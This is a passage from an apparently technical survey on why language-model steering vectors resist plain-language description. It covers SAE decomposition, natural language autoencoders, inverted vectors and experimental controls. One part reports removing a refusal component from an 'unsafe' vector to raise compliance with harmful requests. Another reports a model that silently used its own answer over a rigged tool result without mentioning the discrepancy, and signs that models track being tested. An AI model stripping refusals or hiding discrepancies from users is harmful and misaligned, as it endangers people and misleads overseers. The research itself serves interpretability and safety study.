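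With the skewed data, the vector's cosine similarity to the planted topic was 0.849, so the topic accounted for about 72 percent of its squared length (0.849²). Its AxBench score, which combines concept, instruction-following and fluency on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The score rose to 0.583 when the researchers removed the topic direction, using their knowledge of which examples belonged to which topic. The concept was therefore still in the vector, in the remaining 28 percent or so of its squared length. An activation reader given the vector from the skewed data would probably name the topic. That would be correct for most of the vector, but an unsteered model given the topic as an instruction would not produce the concept.

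Xenos and colleagues designed a filter that needs no topic labels. For each concept, they compute a scatter matrix S, which records how far its activations lie from the common centre and in which directions. They then take the leading eigenvectors of

S_target − r · (average S of the other concepts)

where r is a weight they choose. These eigenvectors are the directions in which the target's activations spread widely and the other concepts' activations do not. Keeping only the part of the vector that lies along them reduced its similarity to the planted topic to 0.071. The filtered vector scored 0.543 on the skewed data, 12 percent less than on the balanced data.

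The experiment used only ten concepts and an unusually severe skew, but the filter also helped on ordinary data. For vectors made by subtracting averages, it raised AxBench scores by 0.28 to 0.36 points on the three models. Ordinary vectors therefore probably contain much that does not help produce the target, although the higher scores do not show what the filter removed.

### Behaviours that have no single direction

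Even perfectly balanced data can produce a mixture if the behaviour has several forms. Suppose that half of the examples differ from their counterparts in one direction and the other half differ by the same amount in a perpendicular direction. The average difference then has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to both directions, and a phrase that describes one half of the examples may not describe the other.

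Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how well individual activation differences agree with their average, the steering vector. They tested Llama 2 7B on 36 multiple-choice datasets and built each vector from 250 examples. In the datasets where steering worked best, the individual differences mostly pointed the same way as the vector. Where it worked worst, they were scattered or even perpendicular to it, and the examples with and without the behaviour overlapped more along the vector. Steering made the desired answer less likely in about a third of the test samples, with the share ranging from 3 to 50 percent by dataset.

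They also built the vectors with seven kinds of prompt, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples or the answer. All seven had similar effects on average, but the similarity between vectors built from the same samples with different prompts ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. The choice of prompt can therefore change a vector without changing its average effect much.

Scattered differences do not prove that the vector is a mixture of describable parts. In his thesis on the same datasets, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun argues that adding a fixed vector is too simple to capture behaviours that the model often represents non-linearly. In that case the right direction would depend on the context, and a list of effects might not describe the average. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model may represent some behaviours they could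 not steer as several separate behaviours. In datasets that were hard to steer, such as one on preferring immediate rewards, the effects often fell into two clusters, sometimes with opposite signs. Either two sub-behaviours or a bias towards one answer label would explain this.

A check that takes little compute comes from Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*. They define a signal-to-noise ratio for the data from which a researcher builds the vector:

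SNR = ‖v‖² / (Tr Σ₊ + Tr Σ₋)

Here v is the difference between the averages, and each trace sums the variance of one class over all the entries of the activation. This ratio measures how well the two classes separate before steering, unlike the ratio that Fonseca Rivera and Africa used to predict detection. Across six models and 38 datasets, its correlation with the effect of steering was 0.76, and it was still 0.74 after controlling for differences between datasets.

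To find out why, they made artificial activations by adding several random directions to a known direction for the behaviour. The ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely the vector matched the known direction, and only at −0.33 with the number of random directions active at once. This suggests that vectors with low separation tend to contain other content. The results are correlations, though, and the tests on real models used only multiple-choice questions.

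High separation would not rule out an accidental component either. If 90 percent of the examples in one class shared a topic and few in the other class did, the topic would help separate the classes and could raise the ratio. The random directions in the artificial data did not differ systematically between the classes, so that experiment could not detect this problem.

### Different vectors with the same effect

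A mixed vector may also contain parts that do nothing visible. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that the behaviour of a steered model cannot determine which vector an experimenter added. For a small steering strength, the model's output scores o change approximately in proportion to the vector:

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

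J is the matrix of derivatives of the output scores with respect to the activation. If some vector n satisfies Jn = 0, then

J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

so v and v + n have the same effect. Any multiple of n will do, so there are infinitely many such vectors, and some of them point in very different directions from v.

The proof holds only under this approximation. J also changes with the prompt, so n would have to satisfy the equation, at least approximately, for every prompt. The shape of J does not guarantee that such a vector exists, because the models score far more tokens than there are numbers in an activation. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely instead on the observation that many directions tend to have little effect in large networks.

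The researchers tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with steering vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They added random perpendicular vectors of length 1 to each steering vector and compared the replies, using classifiers that rate each trait. They measured the difference by Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of the scores, and counted values below 0.2 as negligible. The average d was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. In a larger test with 50 directions per trait, however, d reached 0.265 on Llama and 0.291 on Qwen for sentiment, and 0.243 on Llama for politeness.

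Another way to build each vector is to take the first principal component of the activations. The similarity between the two versions ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their effects differed by at most 0.252. For sentiment on Llama, the two versions pointed partly in opposite directions, yet their effects differed by only 0.191.

These experiments don't fully support the conclusion. Random vectors usually have little effect unless they are long, as Lindsey's injections also showed, so a unit-length addition may be too small to test whether two substantially different vectors are equivalent. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary unless the researcher fixes it. Two nearly opposite vectors may have similar effects because neither affects the trait much. The dissimilar vectors that Wang and colleagues trained for the same function are better evidence, because those vectors clearly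 worked.

The result matters for description even in a limited form. Suppose that c in the earlier example has no effect on the replies. "Talks about medicine and refers to research studies" is then a complete description of the behaviour for both a + b and a + b + c. An activation reader that has access to all of v might also report c. If the unsteered model acted on that extra phrase, the plug-in test would count it against the reader, even though the phrase is true of the vector. Conversely, an accurate description of the replies may not reveal what is in this particular vector. That matters to a researcher who wants to know how the vector works inside the model, but not to one who only wants to reproduce the behaviour.

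### Splitting a vector with a sparse autoencoder

A researcher can try to list the parts of a mixed vector by feeding it to a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and reading the labels of the directions with the largest coefficients. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) showed that this list can be misleading, using a corrigibility vector built from 340 pairs of prompts on Gemma 2 2B and an SAE that other researchers had trained on that model's activations.

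An SAE computes its coefficients as

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

where W_enc is a matrix, b_enc is a fixed vector called the bias, and σ sets small and negative values to zero. The steering vector is much shorter than an ordinary activation, so b_enc dominates the sum. Mayne and colleagues showed this by feeding the SAE a vector of zeros, which has no content at all. Four of its five largest coefficients were for the same directions as the steering vector's. The largest was 89.06 for the zeros and 95.04 for the steering vector.

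Making the steering vector longer does not solve the problem. The bias offsets the component that all ordinary activations share. For instance, along the direction with the largest coefficient, ordinary activations are strongly negative and the bias is 86.20, so the two roughly cancel. A vector made by subtraction lacks this component, and multiplying the vector by a constant cannot restore it.

The SAE also cannot use negative coefficients, but a difference between two sets of activations needs them. Of the directions that were active on either kind of prompt, 51.2 percent were more active on the prompts without the behaviour. The vector reduces these, and the SAE gives them a coefficient of zero. It can even report the wrong direction instead. If the vector contains −k times a direction d₁, and another direction d₂ has a similarity of −0.82 to d₁, then the contribution along d₂ is

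−k · (−0.82) = 0.82k

which is positive. The SAE therefore reports that the vector adds d₂, when it would be more natural to say that it removes d₁. Mayne and colleagues found a pair of directions with exactly this relationship, in which d₂ was rarely active on either kind of prompt.

Some researchers suggest running the SAE on the two sets of activations separately and subtracting the coefficients. The SAE would then receive only ordinary activations, and the differences could be negative, but each run would add its own error. Others keep the SAE's directions and search for the coefficients by optimisation, which avoids the problem with the bias but not necessarily the one with negative coefficients.

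#### Decomposing the replies

Decomposing what the steered model writes also avoids both problems. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) had Gemma 2 2B write 896 short texts with each vector. They ran the texts back through the model without the vector, applied an SAE to the activations, and subtracted the average coefficients for unsteered texts. The SAE therefore received only activations on text, and a coefficient could rise or fall relative to unsteered text.

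One SAE direction was active on the names of months after a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with it made the model write the digits of years, an effect that a description based on the month names would have missed. The list of effects also needs careful interpretation, because the largest change was in a very common direction with no clear meaning.

Chalnev and colleagues used these measurements to build vectors that raise one chosen direction and change others as little as possible. On nine topics, the new vectors averaged 0.36, compared with 0.22 for vectors made by subtracting averages, on a score that multiplies success at the topic by coherence. Reducing side effects may partly explain the higher score. A researcher who only wants to describe a vector can use the list of changes without building a new vector, but the list covers only concepts for which the SAE has a direction.

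#### An SAE trained on differences

Hiramatsu and colleagues trained a new SAE on activation differences, so a steering vector resembles the inputs the SAE was trained on. They paired each token's activation in texts that had the target property with the most similar activation in the other texts, then took the difference, which cancels much of what depends on the token itself. The SAE had only 16 directions, with an average of four active on each difference, and it reconstructed each difference as a sum of the active directions without a bias. Because it learns from differences, it can represent a reduction in something as its own direction.

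For biomedical questions on Qwen2.5-7B, the decomposition gave four parts at the later of the two layers: terms for cell signalling and gene regulation, terms for treatments and procedures, references to research findings, and discussion of diseases. To check that these were narrower than the original vector, the researchers steered with each one on 128 instructions and had a language model name the most prominent change in each reply. The named changes had an average similarity of 0.329 for the parts and 0.205 for the original vector. Part of such gains came from how the researchers selected directions, since the same selection also improved a random sample of differences.

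The original vector is not always a broad mixture. At one layer of the same model, a vector for unsafe replies mostly produced talk of cyberattacks, and its consistency, 0.504, was higher than the average for its parts. The description "cyberattacks" would have covered much of its effect.

The other unsafe vectors show why a mixture can hide what it contains. Hiramatsu and colleagues built them by subtracting activations on safe replies from activations on seriously harmful ones, and expected steering to make the models comply with harmful requests. It mostly did not. The decomposition found parts that refuse requests, call them illegal or leave out the requested details. The researchers removed one such part r from the vector, with both scaled to length 1:

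v' = v − (v · r) r

They then measured compliance on a standard set of harmful requests, where a higher score means a more useful answer.

| Model and layer | Unsteered | Original unsafe vector | Refusal part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 13 | 0.018 | 0.057 | 0.352 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 20 | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.046 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.084 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

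The large increase at layer 13 of Qwen suggests that the refusal part had been cancelling much of the vector's effect. The increases elsewhere were small, and at layer 23 of Llama the vector had no clear effect with or without that part. In the plug-in test, an instruction to comply with harmful requests would reasonably describe what the builders wanted, but it could not match a vector whose parts cancel.

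### When a list of effects is enough

If each part of a mixture can be described, a list of those descriptions describes the mixture. This explanation therefore predicts that the gap closed will rise as a description adds more of the vector's effects. In Hewitt and colleagues' experiments, long descriptions beat single synonyms, which is consistent with this prediction. But the evidence is weak, because each trained word had one intended target and the extra sentences may just have explained that target better. A stricter test would start with a vector whose parts are known and add one part at a time to its description.

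A simple list of effects may still be inadequate. A description of the unsafe vector needs to include the relative strengths of its parts, because an instruction to both comply and refuse leaves unclear which should dominate. Some parts may also be hard to name. Hiramatsu and colleagues kept only two to seven of the 16 directions in each case. They warn that some of the others may capture subtle changes of tone or just noise, although they also dropped directions that were duplicates or irrelevant to the data. Finally, a small model may follow one instruction well but fail to follow five at once, which would lower the score of even a complete list.

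If a list covers every effect that careful readers can find in the replies, and a model that can follow such lists still does not reproduce the behaviour from it, then a mixture of describable effects does not fully explain why the vector was hard to describe.

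## Descriptions that are correct but too coarse

A description can cover every effect of a vector and still fail the plug-in test because it leaves out a detail that the unsteered model needs to reproduce them. "Gives short answers" is true of a vector that makes a model answer in exactly one sentence, but a model told to give short answers may write a paragraph. Here the describer has found the right kind of behaviour, and a more precise description exists.

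Descriptions can be coarse in several ways:

| What is missing | What the vector does | Coarse description | Likely result in the plug-in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | Makes the model answer in exactly one sentence | Gives short answers | The model writes several sentences |
| Scope | Makes the model refuse medical questions | Refuses questions | The model refuses nearly everything |
| Condition | Makes the model take risks when a trigger appears | Takes risks | The model takes risks all the time |
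| Direction | Makes the model care less about wealth | Changes the model's attitude to wealth | The model may come to care more about wealth |

When a description omits the scope or condition of a behaviour, the unsteered model given that description overdoes the behaviour. For example, if a steering vector makes a model refuse only medical questions and the description is "refuses questions", an experimenter who scored only medical questions would find that the description closed the whole gap between the unsteered and steered models. The error would appear only on other questions, which the steered model answers and the unsteered model with the description refuses.

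### A vector that produces exactly one sentence

Suppose a model normally writes 43 sentences per reply and a steering vector makes it write exactly one. The experimenter gives the unsteered model three descriptions in turn and scores the replies in two ways. All the numbers are invented.

| Description given to the unsteered model | Average sentences | Gap closed on the average | Replies of exactly one sentence | Gap closed on that share |
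|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gives short answers | 7 | 86% | 5% | 5% |
| Answers in one or two sentences | 1.5 | 99% | 50% | 50% |
| Answers in exactly one sentence | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The description "gives short answers" looks nearly complete when scored by average length, where it gets (43 − 7) / (43 − 1), or 86 percent, but it fails almost completely when scored by the share of one-sentence replies. The plug-in test can therefore detect a missing detail only if the score depends on that detail.

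Similarly, in Hewitt and colleagues' data, the most common synonym for the word they used for single-sentence replies closed 86 percent of the gap in average sentence count, which works out to replies of about seven sentences.

A true description can also say almost nothing. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, points out that whatever follows from a true description is also true. "Answers in exactly one sentence" implies "gives short answers", which implies "affects the length of replies". The paper measures how informative a description c is by

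I(c) = −log μ(c)

where μ(c) is the share of activations that c is true of. The same measure works for a collection of steering vectors. If one vector in 64 produces single sentences and one in 8 shortens replies, the two descriptions carry 6 and 3 bits (using logarithms to base 2). A description that is true of every vector carries none. A describer rewarded only for truth can therefore do well by being vague, as the natural language autoencoder that Bazzani and Mossing rewarded for true statements throughout training did.

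### True accounts against nearly identical false ones

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), by contrast, usually produce detailed descriptions, but much of the detail is unreliable. The detail is there because training rewards text from which a second model can reconstruct the activation. Denamganaï tested how well this reconstruction distinguishes true descriptions of an activation from false ones.

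The experiment used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and activations from 40 real conversations with a chatbot. For each activation h, the NLA wrote an account, and its reconstructor turned that account and eight competing ones back into activations. Each account c received the score

score(c) = cos(AR(c), h)

where AR(c) is the activation rebuilt from c. A person who reads an NLA's text has no access to h, so this test should be easier than the one a person faces. The original account won a comparison if it scored higher than its competitor, so guessing would win half of them.

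The original account won all 320 comparisons against accounts of other conversations. The other competitors were rewrites of the original, in which another model changed one, two or four claims and left 96 to 98 percent of the words unchanged. Denamganaï kept only the rewrites that a judge confirmed had changed in meaning. The original won between 56 and 64 percent of the comparisons against these. With one changed claim, it won 60.2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 47 to 73 percent, which includes chance.

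In one conversation, the NLA's account contained nine claims, including that the user was asking about trademark compliance. The competing version differed only in replacing "trademark" with "copyright". Both versions place the activation among questions about intellectual property law, and reconstruction barely distinguishes them. False accounts like this one also picked out their own activation from all 40 almost as often as the originals did, 94.9 percent of the time against 95.0 percent.

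A private code between the two halves of the NLA does not explain the result. When an outside model reworded the accounts without changing their meaning, the typical rebuilt activation moved only 2.1 percent of the distance to another conversation's account. There was also a weak signal of truth, because the original won somewhat more often against false claims than against versions in which Denamganaï swapped single words without deliberately making a claim false. Against those versions, it won 48 to 51 percent of comparisons, which is about chance.

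The experiment is small and covers one NLA. It also assumes that the original descriptions are true, which is doubtful given how many false details NLAs produce. If a claim was already wrong, replacing it with another wrong claim would favor neither version, and the result would move towards 50 percent. The activations came from ordinary conversations, so the experiment does not show how well the NLA would describe a steering vector.

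### Why reconstruction rewards the right region

*Natural language autoencoders*, Anthropic's introduction to the method for general readers, explains that nobody can check directly whether an explanation of an activation is accurate. Training therefore counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. The reward compares the reconstruction with one target and does not test whether the text rules out a similar but false account.

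Accounts of two different conversations differ in dozens of places, and these differences add up to a very different reconstruction. A single changed claim has a much smaller effect, and the geometry makes it smaller still. In Denamganaï's experiment, the rebuilt activation was about 22 degrees away from the true one even with the original account. Changing one word moved the rebuilt activation by 1.6 degrees, in a direction almost perpendicular to that existing error. If θ is the error and δ is a movement exactly perpendicular to it, the new error θ' satisfies

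cos θ' = cos θ · cos δ

With θ = 22° and δ = 1.6°, the error rises by 0.06° to about 22.06°. This matches the average increase that Denamganaï measured for accounts with one false claim. Replacing the account with that of another conversation increased the error by 23.86°. Light rewording that left every claim true increased it by 1.78°, so the reward penalised accurate rewording far more than a false claim that barely changed the wording.

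Denamganaï also proposes a formula for the greatest share of comparisons that a true account could win:

win rate ≤ 1/2 + C·L·w / (σ√(2π))

Here w is the share of the wording that changed, L is how quickly the reconstruction turns as the wording changes, σ is the random variation in scores between conversations, and C is a constant. With 2 percent of the wording changed, the limit is close to one half unless L is large compared with σ. The formula assumes that the reconstructor responds smoothly to wording and that the variation is normally distributed. Denamganaï presents it as a conjecture, and the measurements are consistent with it but do not establish it for other NLAs.

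Other studies found the same weakness. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) changed each of 1,517 claims from a released NLA and measured how much the reconstruction worsened. It reports cases where the reconstruction depends on the wording of a false claim. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an NLA that started from deliberately false summaries reconstructed activations almost as well as the honest version.

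Sviatoslav Chalnev independently developed a similar method in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*. According to Denamganaï, the method's texts identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. Chalnev nevertheless calls them mostly guesses about the surrounding text rather than good descriptions of the activation.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

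In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) make a more general argument that distinguishes the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part that states what the activation does. In their example, an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the description includes the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news.

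The reconstructor may need only the words "sorry" and "unfortunately" to find the right region. In that case, deleting the claim about softening bad news would not affect the score. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words moved the reconstruction. The reward therefore doesn't test whether the claim about the activation's role is true.

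An experiment on the model can test that claim. Šekrst and Geld cite earlier research in which a Claude model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal feature for Texas and substituted one for California, it answered "Sacramento". If the feature had not represented the state, the answer should not have changed in this way. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first suggests how the model gets from Dallas to Austin.

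One objection is that claims about what an activation does can affect reconstruction. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in an NLA's text, steering with the resulting vector changed which numbers the model chose. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edited word selected a different region of activation space, and that the model's answers, not the reconstruction score, showed what that region did. The result also fits several accounts of the activation, such as a belief about rewards or a representation of the instructions.

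The argument is philosophical, with no new experiment. Its main example assumes the extreme case in which a claim adds nothing to the reconstruction, whereas real claims often add something. The distinction still matters for steering vectors, because the plug-in test needs the part of the description that states the effect. "Sorry and unfortunately" might be enough to identify a vector, but those words don't specify whether an unsteered model should apologise more, apologise less or deliver bad news gently.

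### The autoencoder developers' own checks

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already conceded much of the criticism in May 2026, five months before Šekrst and Geld's paper. For instance, they tested the reconstructor as a fact-checker by deleting individual claims about the input. Deleting true claims damaged reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the topic damaged it more than deleting unrelated ones.

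The trends were noisy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims. If it reliably penalised false claims, training should gradually remove them, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Šekrst and Geld think the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the text's topic, and that true claims are the closest on average. Denamganaï's results fit this explanation, although the win rate of about 60 percent is also consistent with a small effect of truth itself.

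The developers treat NLA texts as a source of hypotheses and test them by other means. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt written in English. The NLA's texts suggested that the model took the user to be a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data and found examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language.

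In another case, the researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and rigged a calculation tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's texts suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and used it instead of the tool's result. To check, the researchers built an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output. The graph showed that the model had computed the answer early and that this answer influenced the reply more than the tool's result did.

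The researchers had no direct check for whether the model believes it is being tested, so they varied conditions that ought to affect that belief. The NLA's texts mentioned testing in more than 5 percent of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4 percent in ordinary coding sessions. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same in all of them. Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but argue that it could be responding to the artificial style of the prompts rather than representing a belief about testing.

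A description of a steering vector is easier to check than a description of a belief, because the experimenter can add the vector, read the replies and test every part of the description against them. But the developers recommend reading NLA texts for recurring themes and giving less weight to individual details. An experimenter who follows this advice will tend to end up with a description such as "something about length", which is true but too coarse for the plug-in test.

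### Vectors that detect a concept and suppress it

A description may also name the right concept but get the vector's effect backwards. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, call a steering vector inverted if it separates texts with a concept from texts without it, but makes the model show the concept less when added.

They worked with attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information between token positions. They used the difference method to build a vector for each head. They measured how well each vector detected the concept with AUC, the probability that a random text with the concept lies further along the vector than a random text without it (0.5 is chance). They then steered each head that detected the concept well, one at a time, at more than 40 strengths, and discarded the strengths that degraded the model's answers.

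The tests covered three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and five concepts: corrigibility, wealth-seeking, a preference for immediate rewards, refusal and truthfulness. For each of the 15 combinations of model and concept, the team picked the three vectors with the strongest reversed effect and confirmed the effect on new questions. One vector in Qwen 2.5 14B detected wealth-seeking with an AUC of 0.97, yet the model's wealth-seeking score fell steadily as the steering strength rose. The team chose all 45 vectors for their reversed effect, so the study does not show how common such vectors are.

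Earlier work found that steering sometimes backfires, but usually on a minority of inputs and with vectors that separated the two classes poorly. Here the average effect was reversed even though the vectors separated the classes well. Torop and colleagues also found that adding an inverted vector made the later heads that detect the concept respond as if it were absent. The direction of the change in these heads correctly classified 81 percent of vectors as inverted or ordinary before the model generated any text.

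They applied this to an existing method that steers many heads at once, reversing the sign of any vector that seemed inverted. Results improved in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9 to 138 percent.

Torop and colleagues did not ask any describer to put these vectors into words, so the rest of this paragraph is inference. An activation reader learns from activations on text, so it would probably describe the Qwen vector as "seeking wealth", the kind of text the vector detects. An outside model that compared the replies would report the opposite. The first description would be correct about what the vector detects, but only the second would reproduce the steered behaviour.

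Suppose that a judge rates wealth-seeking from 1 to 4, and that the unsteered model scores 2.0 and the steered model 1.5. If the description "seeks wealth" raises the unsteered model's score to 3.0, the gap closed is

(3.0 − 2.0) / (1.5 − 2.0) = −200%

If the opposite description, "shows little interest in wealth", brings the score to 1.6, it closes 80 percent of the gap. A large negative value is therefore a reason to reverse the description and test it again, since the concept may well be right. "Concerns wealth" would be true but too coarse. "Seeks wealth" correctly describes what the vector detects but not its effect.

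### A finer question or a better describer

A weak describer can't find the concept, so the remedy is a better describer. If the description is too coarse, the same describer may give a better one when the experimenter asks about the missing detail, such as how long the replies are, which requests the behaviour applies to, whether something has to trigger it, and whether the vector increases or reduces it. If the new description closes much more of the gap, the original was too coarse. The questions should be open-ended, because a question like "Does the model answer in one sentence?" reveals the answer.

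NLAs do not accept questions, so the experimenter has to refine their descriptions another way, such as by reading the steered replies and editing them by hand to match. This can show that an adequate description exists, but that description then comes partly from the experimenter.

Asking for more detail does not always produce a better description. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested publicly released activation oracles for Qwen3 models and found that their answers were often too vague to prove wrong. When pushed to be specific, the oracles confidently made things up. A vague answer that looks like a coarse description may therefore be a guess from general knowledge.

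Evidence also suggests that vagueness comes partly from how these readers are trained. *Building Better Activation Oracles* found that better training data produced modest but significant reductions in both vagueness and hallucination. Denamganaï's results suggest that reconstruction scores may discard useful information. A simple classifier trained on the NLA reconstructor's output distinguished original accounts from versions with superficial changes better than the cosine score did (AUC 0.903 versus 0.533). Denamganaï has not yet tested the classifier on the accounts with false claims.

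Sometimes a description lacks a detail because the describing model never received it, for example when rescaling removes the steering strength from an activation reader's input. Better questions or training cannot recover that detail, but an outside model can count the sentences in the replies.

Even an exact description can score badly if the unsteered model cannot follow it. For example, the older Gemma model could not keep to a stated word count. If the description "answer in exactly one sentence" failed for that reason, more specific wording would not help.

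## Controls that tell the explanations apart

When a description closes only a fifth of the gap between the unsteered and steered models, any of the five explanations could be responsible. An experimenter can separate them by changing one thing at a time and checking whether the failure remains. Four changes matter most:

- A better describer. If it finds wording that works, the original describer was weak.
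- A lower steering strength. If the description works there, abnormal activations were at least part of the problem.
- A longer text. If it works, the original description left out either a separate effect or a detail of an effect it had named.
- A search for the best text. If it finds understandable wording that works, the target was never ineffable.

Here, a target behaviour is ineffable if no understandable text closes most of the gap in a plug-in test. If the controls work, the failure should persist through all four changes only when the target is ineffable. But it would also persist if the supposedly better describer were no better or the search were too short, so each control needs a comparison showing that it can succeed when a description exists.

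The table gives the result that each explanation predicts if it is the only cause.

| Control | Ineffable target | Weak describer | Activations outside the normal range | Several effects | Too coarse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted vectors | Describer names them | Describer misses many | Describer names them only at low strength | Describer names single concepts but only part of a planted mixture | Describer gets the concept and loses planted details |
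| Random vectors | No similar behaviour | No similar behaviour | Similar behaviour | No similar behaviour | No similar behaviour |
| Strength sweep | Fluent behaviour but no adequate description at any strength | Same describer fails at every strength | Description works at lower strength | Effects appear at different strengths | Same general description at every strength |
| Second describer | Also fails | Succeeds | Fails if it reads the same disrupted state | Names other effects | Adds detail |
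| Outside model comparing replies | True but inadequate descriptions | Adequate description | Reports repetition or incoherence | Lists several differences | Supplies the missing detail |
| Worked examples | May work where descriptions fail | Work | Fail, or reproduce garbled text | Work | Work |
| Prompt search | No understandable text works | Finds a text that works | Finds one only for lower strengths | Finds a text with several instructions | Finds a more exact version |
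| Describing the parts | At least one part resists description | Parts are as hard as the whole | Shorter parts are easier to name | The list of descriptions closes the gap | One part dominates and needs more detail |
| Line-up against near misses | No candidate clearly fits | A rival beats the description | Judge cannot choose from garbled replies | A longer list beats the description | Description ties with rivals that differ in a detail |
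| Fine-tuning on steered replies | Copy shows the behaviour but cannot describe it | Copy may describe it | Copy learns garbled text | Copy may name more effects | Copy may add detail |

Some explanations predict similar results for the same control, so one control is rarely enough to tell them apart. If two explanations hold at once, the results will be a mix of what each one predicts.

### Planted vectors and the ceiling of the plug-in test

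The experimenter can measure how good the describer is by planting vectors built from known concepts. She scales them to the length of the unknown vector, adds them at the same layer and token positions, and asks the same describer the same question. If the describer names a fraction p of the planted concepts, its failure on the unknown vector multiplies the odds that no description exists by 1 / (1 − p). Published success rates range from almost zero to over 90 percent, so a rate from another setup is of little use.

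The planted concepts should be of the same kind as the suspected target, because a describer that names nouns well may do badly on habits. The planted vectors should also match the unknown one in length. Hewitt and colleagues noticed that training could make their new words' vectors unusually long, and they tested a penalty that kept the length near 1. Vectors of equal length can still differ greatly in how much they change the replies, so the planted vectors should match the unknown one in the size of their effect too.

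Two targets with equally strong effects can still differ in how easy they are to describe. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and tuned each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Activation oracles then identified the quirk 41.1 percent of the time on average, but only 10.8 percent of the time in models that had learned it from altered examples in their original training data. These were fine-tuned models, not steering vectors, but the result probably carries over. A target that researchers planted in the most convenient way may be much easier to describe than one that arose otherwise, so it is safer to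 plant the same concept by several methods.

Planted vectors also calibrate the plug-in test, since the experimenter knows their correct descriptions. If those descriptions close only 60 percent of the gap on average, the unsteered model has trouble following such instructions, and a description of an unknown vector that closes 55 percent is close to the best available.

The calibration should include questions on which the vector has no effect. When Szablewski and colleagues tried to produce their quirks with instructions instead of training, the instructed models showed the quirk in up to 12.5 percent of replies to unrelated prompts, even after the researchers revised the instructions, compared with an average of 0.14 percent for the trained models. A correct description can therefore make a model show a behaviour too widely, and this alone does not make the description bad.

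### Random vectors of the same length

Random vectors test whether the behaviour depends on the direction of v. The experimenter might draw 19, scale each to the length of v, steer with them at the same layer and strength, and have a judge score the replies for the target. If v were no different from a random vector, it would outscore all 19 only one time in 20. If the random vectors produce the same behaviour, a description such as "repeats short phrases" is probably right, and the concept behind v doesn't matter.

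The describer should also describe the random vectors, which should not be labeled as random. This exposes stock answers, such as the "book" that one natural language autoencoder gave for models hiding other words. The judge needs the same kind of check. Szablewski and colleagues had the judge for one quirk assess descriptions of models with a different quirk. For the submarine judge, they estimated that the false-pass rate could reach 6.4 percent at one layer, almost all of it due to a single prompt about a dystopian future with intelligent machines.

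Equal length does not mean equally abnormal activations. In the earlier example, activations typically vary by 10 units in one direction and by half a unit in another, so a steering vector of 5 units along the first moves them by half a standard deviation. For a random direction u of length 1, the average squared distance per unit, in standard deviations, is

E[uᵀ Σ⁻¹ u] = (1/d) Tr Σ⁻¹ = ½ (1/100 + 1/0.25) ≈ 2.0

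where d is the number of dimensions, here 2. A random vector of 5 units therefore moves the activation by about 5 × √2.0 ≈ 7 standard deviations. Random vectors may then break the model when v does not, which would make v look more special than it is.

A fairer comparison is to randomly reassign which of the texts used to compute v count as showing the behaviour, subtract the averages again and rescale the result. These vectors mostly point in directions along which activations really vary. Another option is the reversed vector −v, which gives a push of exactly the same size by either measure but may have a meaning of its own.

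### A sweep that tracks behaviour and naming together

The strength sweep can sort steered replies into the three categories that Fan and colleagues use (concept missing, concept present and coherent, or incoherent). At each strength, the experimenter records the share of replies in each category and whether the describer names the vector, and uses the steered score at that strength to calculate the gap closed.

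This sorting works only when the vector's target concept is named, because the judge receives the concept along with the reply. For an unlabelled vector, the judge can rate how closely replies resemble a sample generated at some reference strength, but this will bias the results toward that strength.

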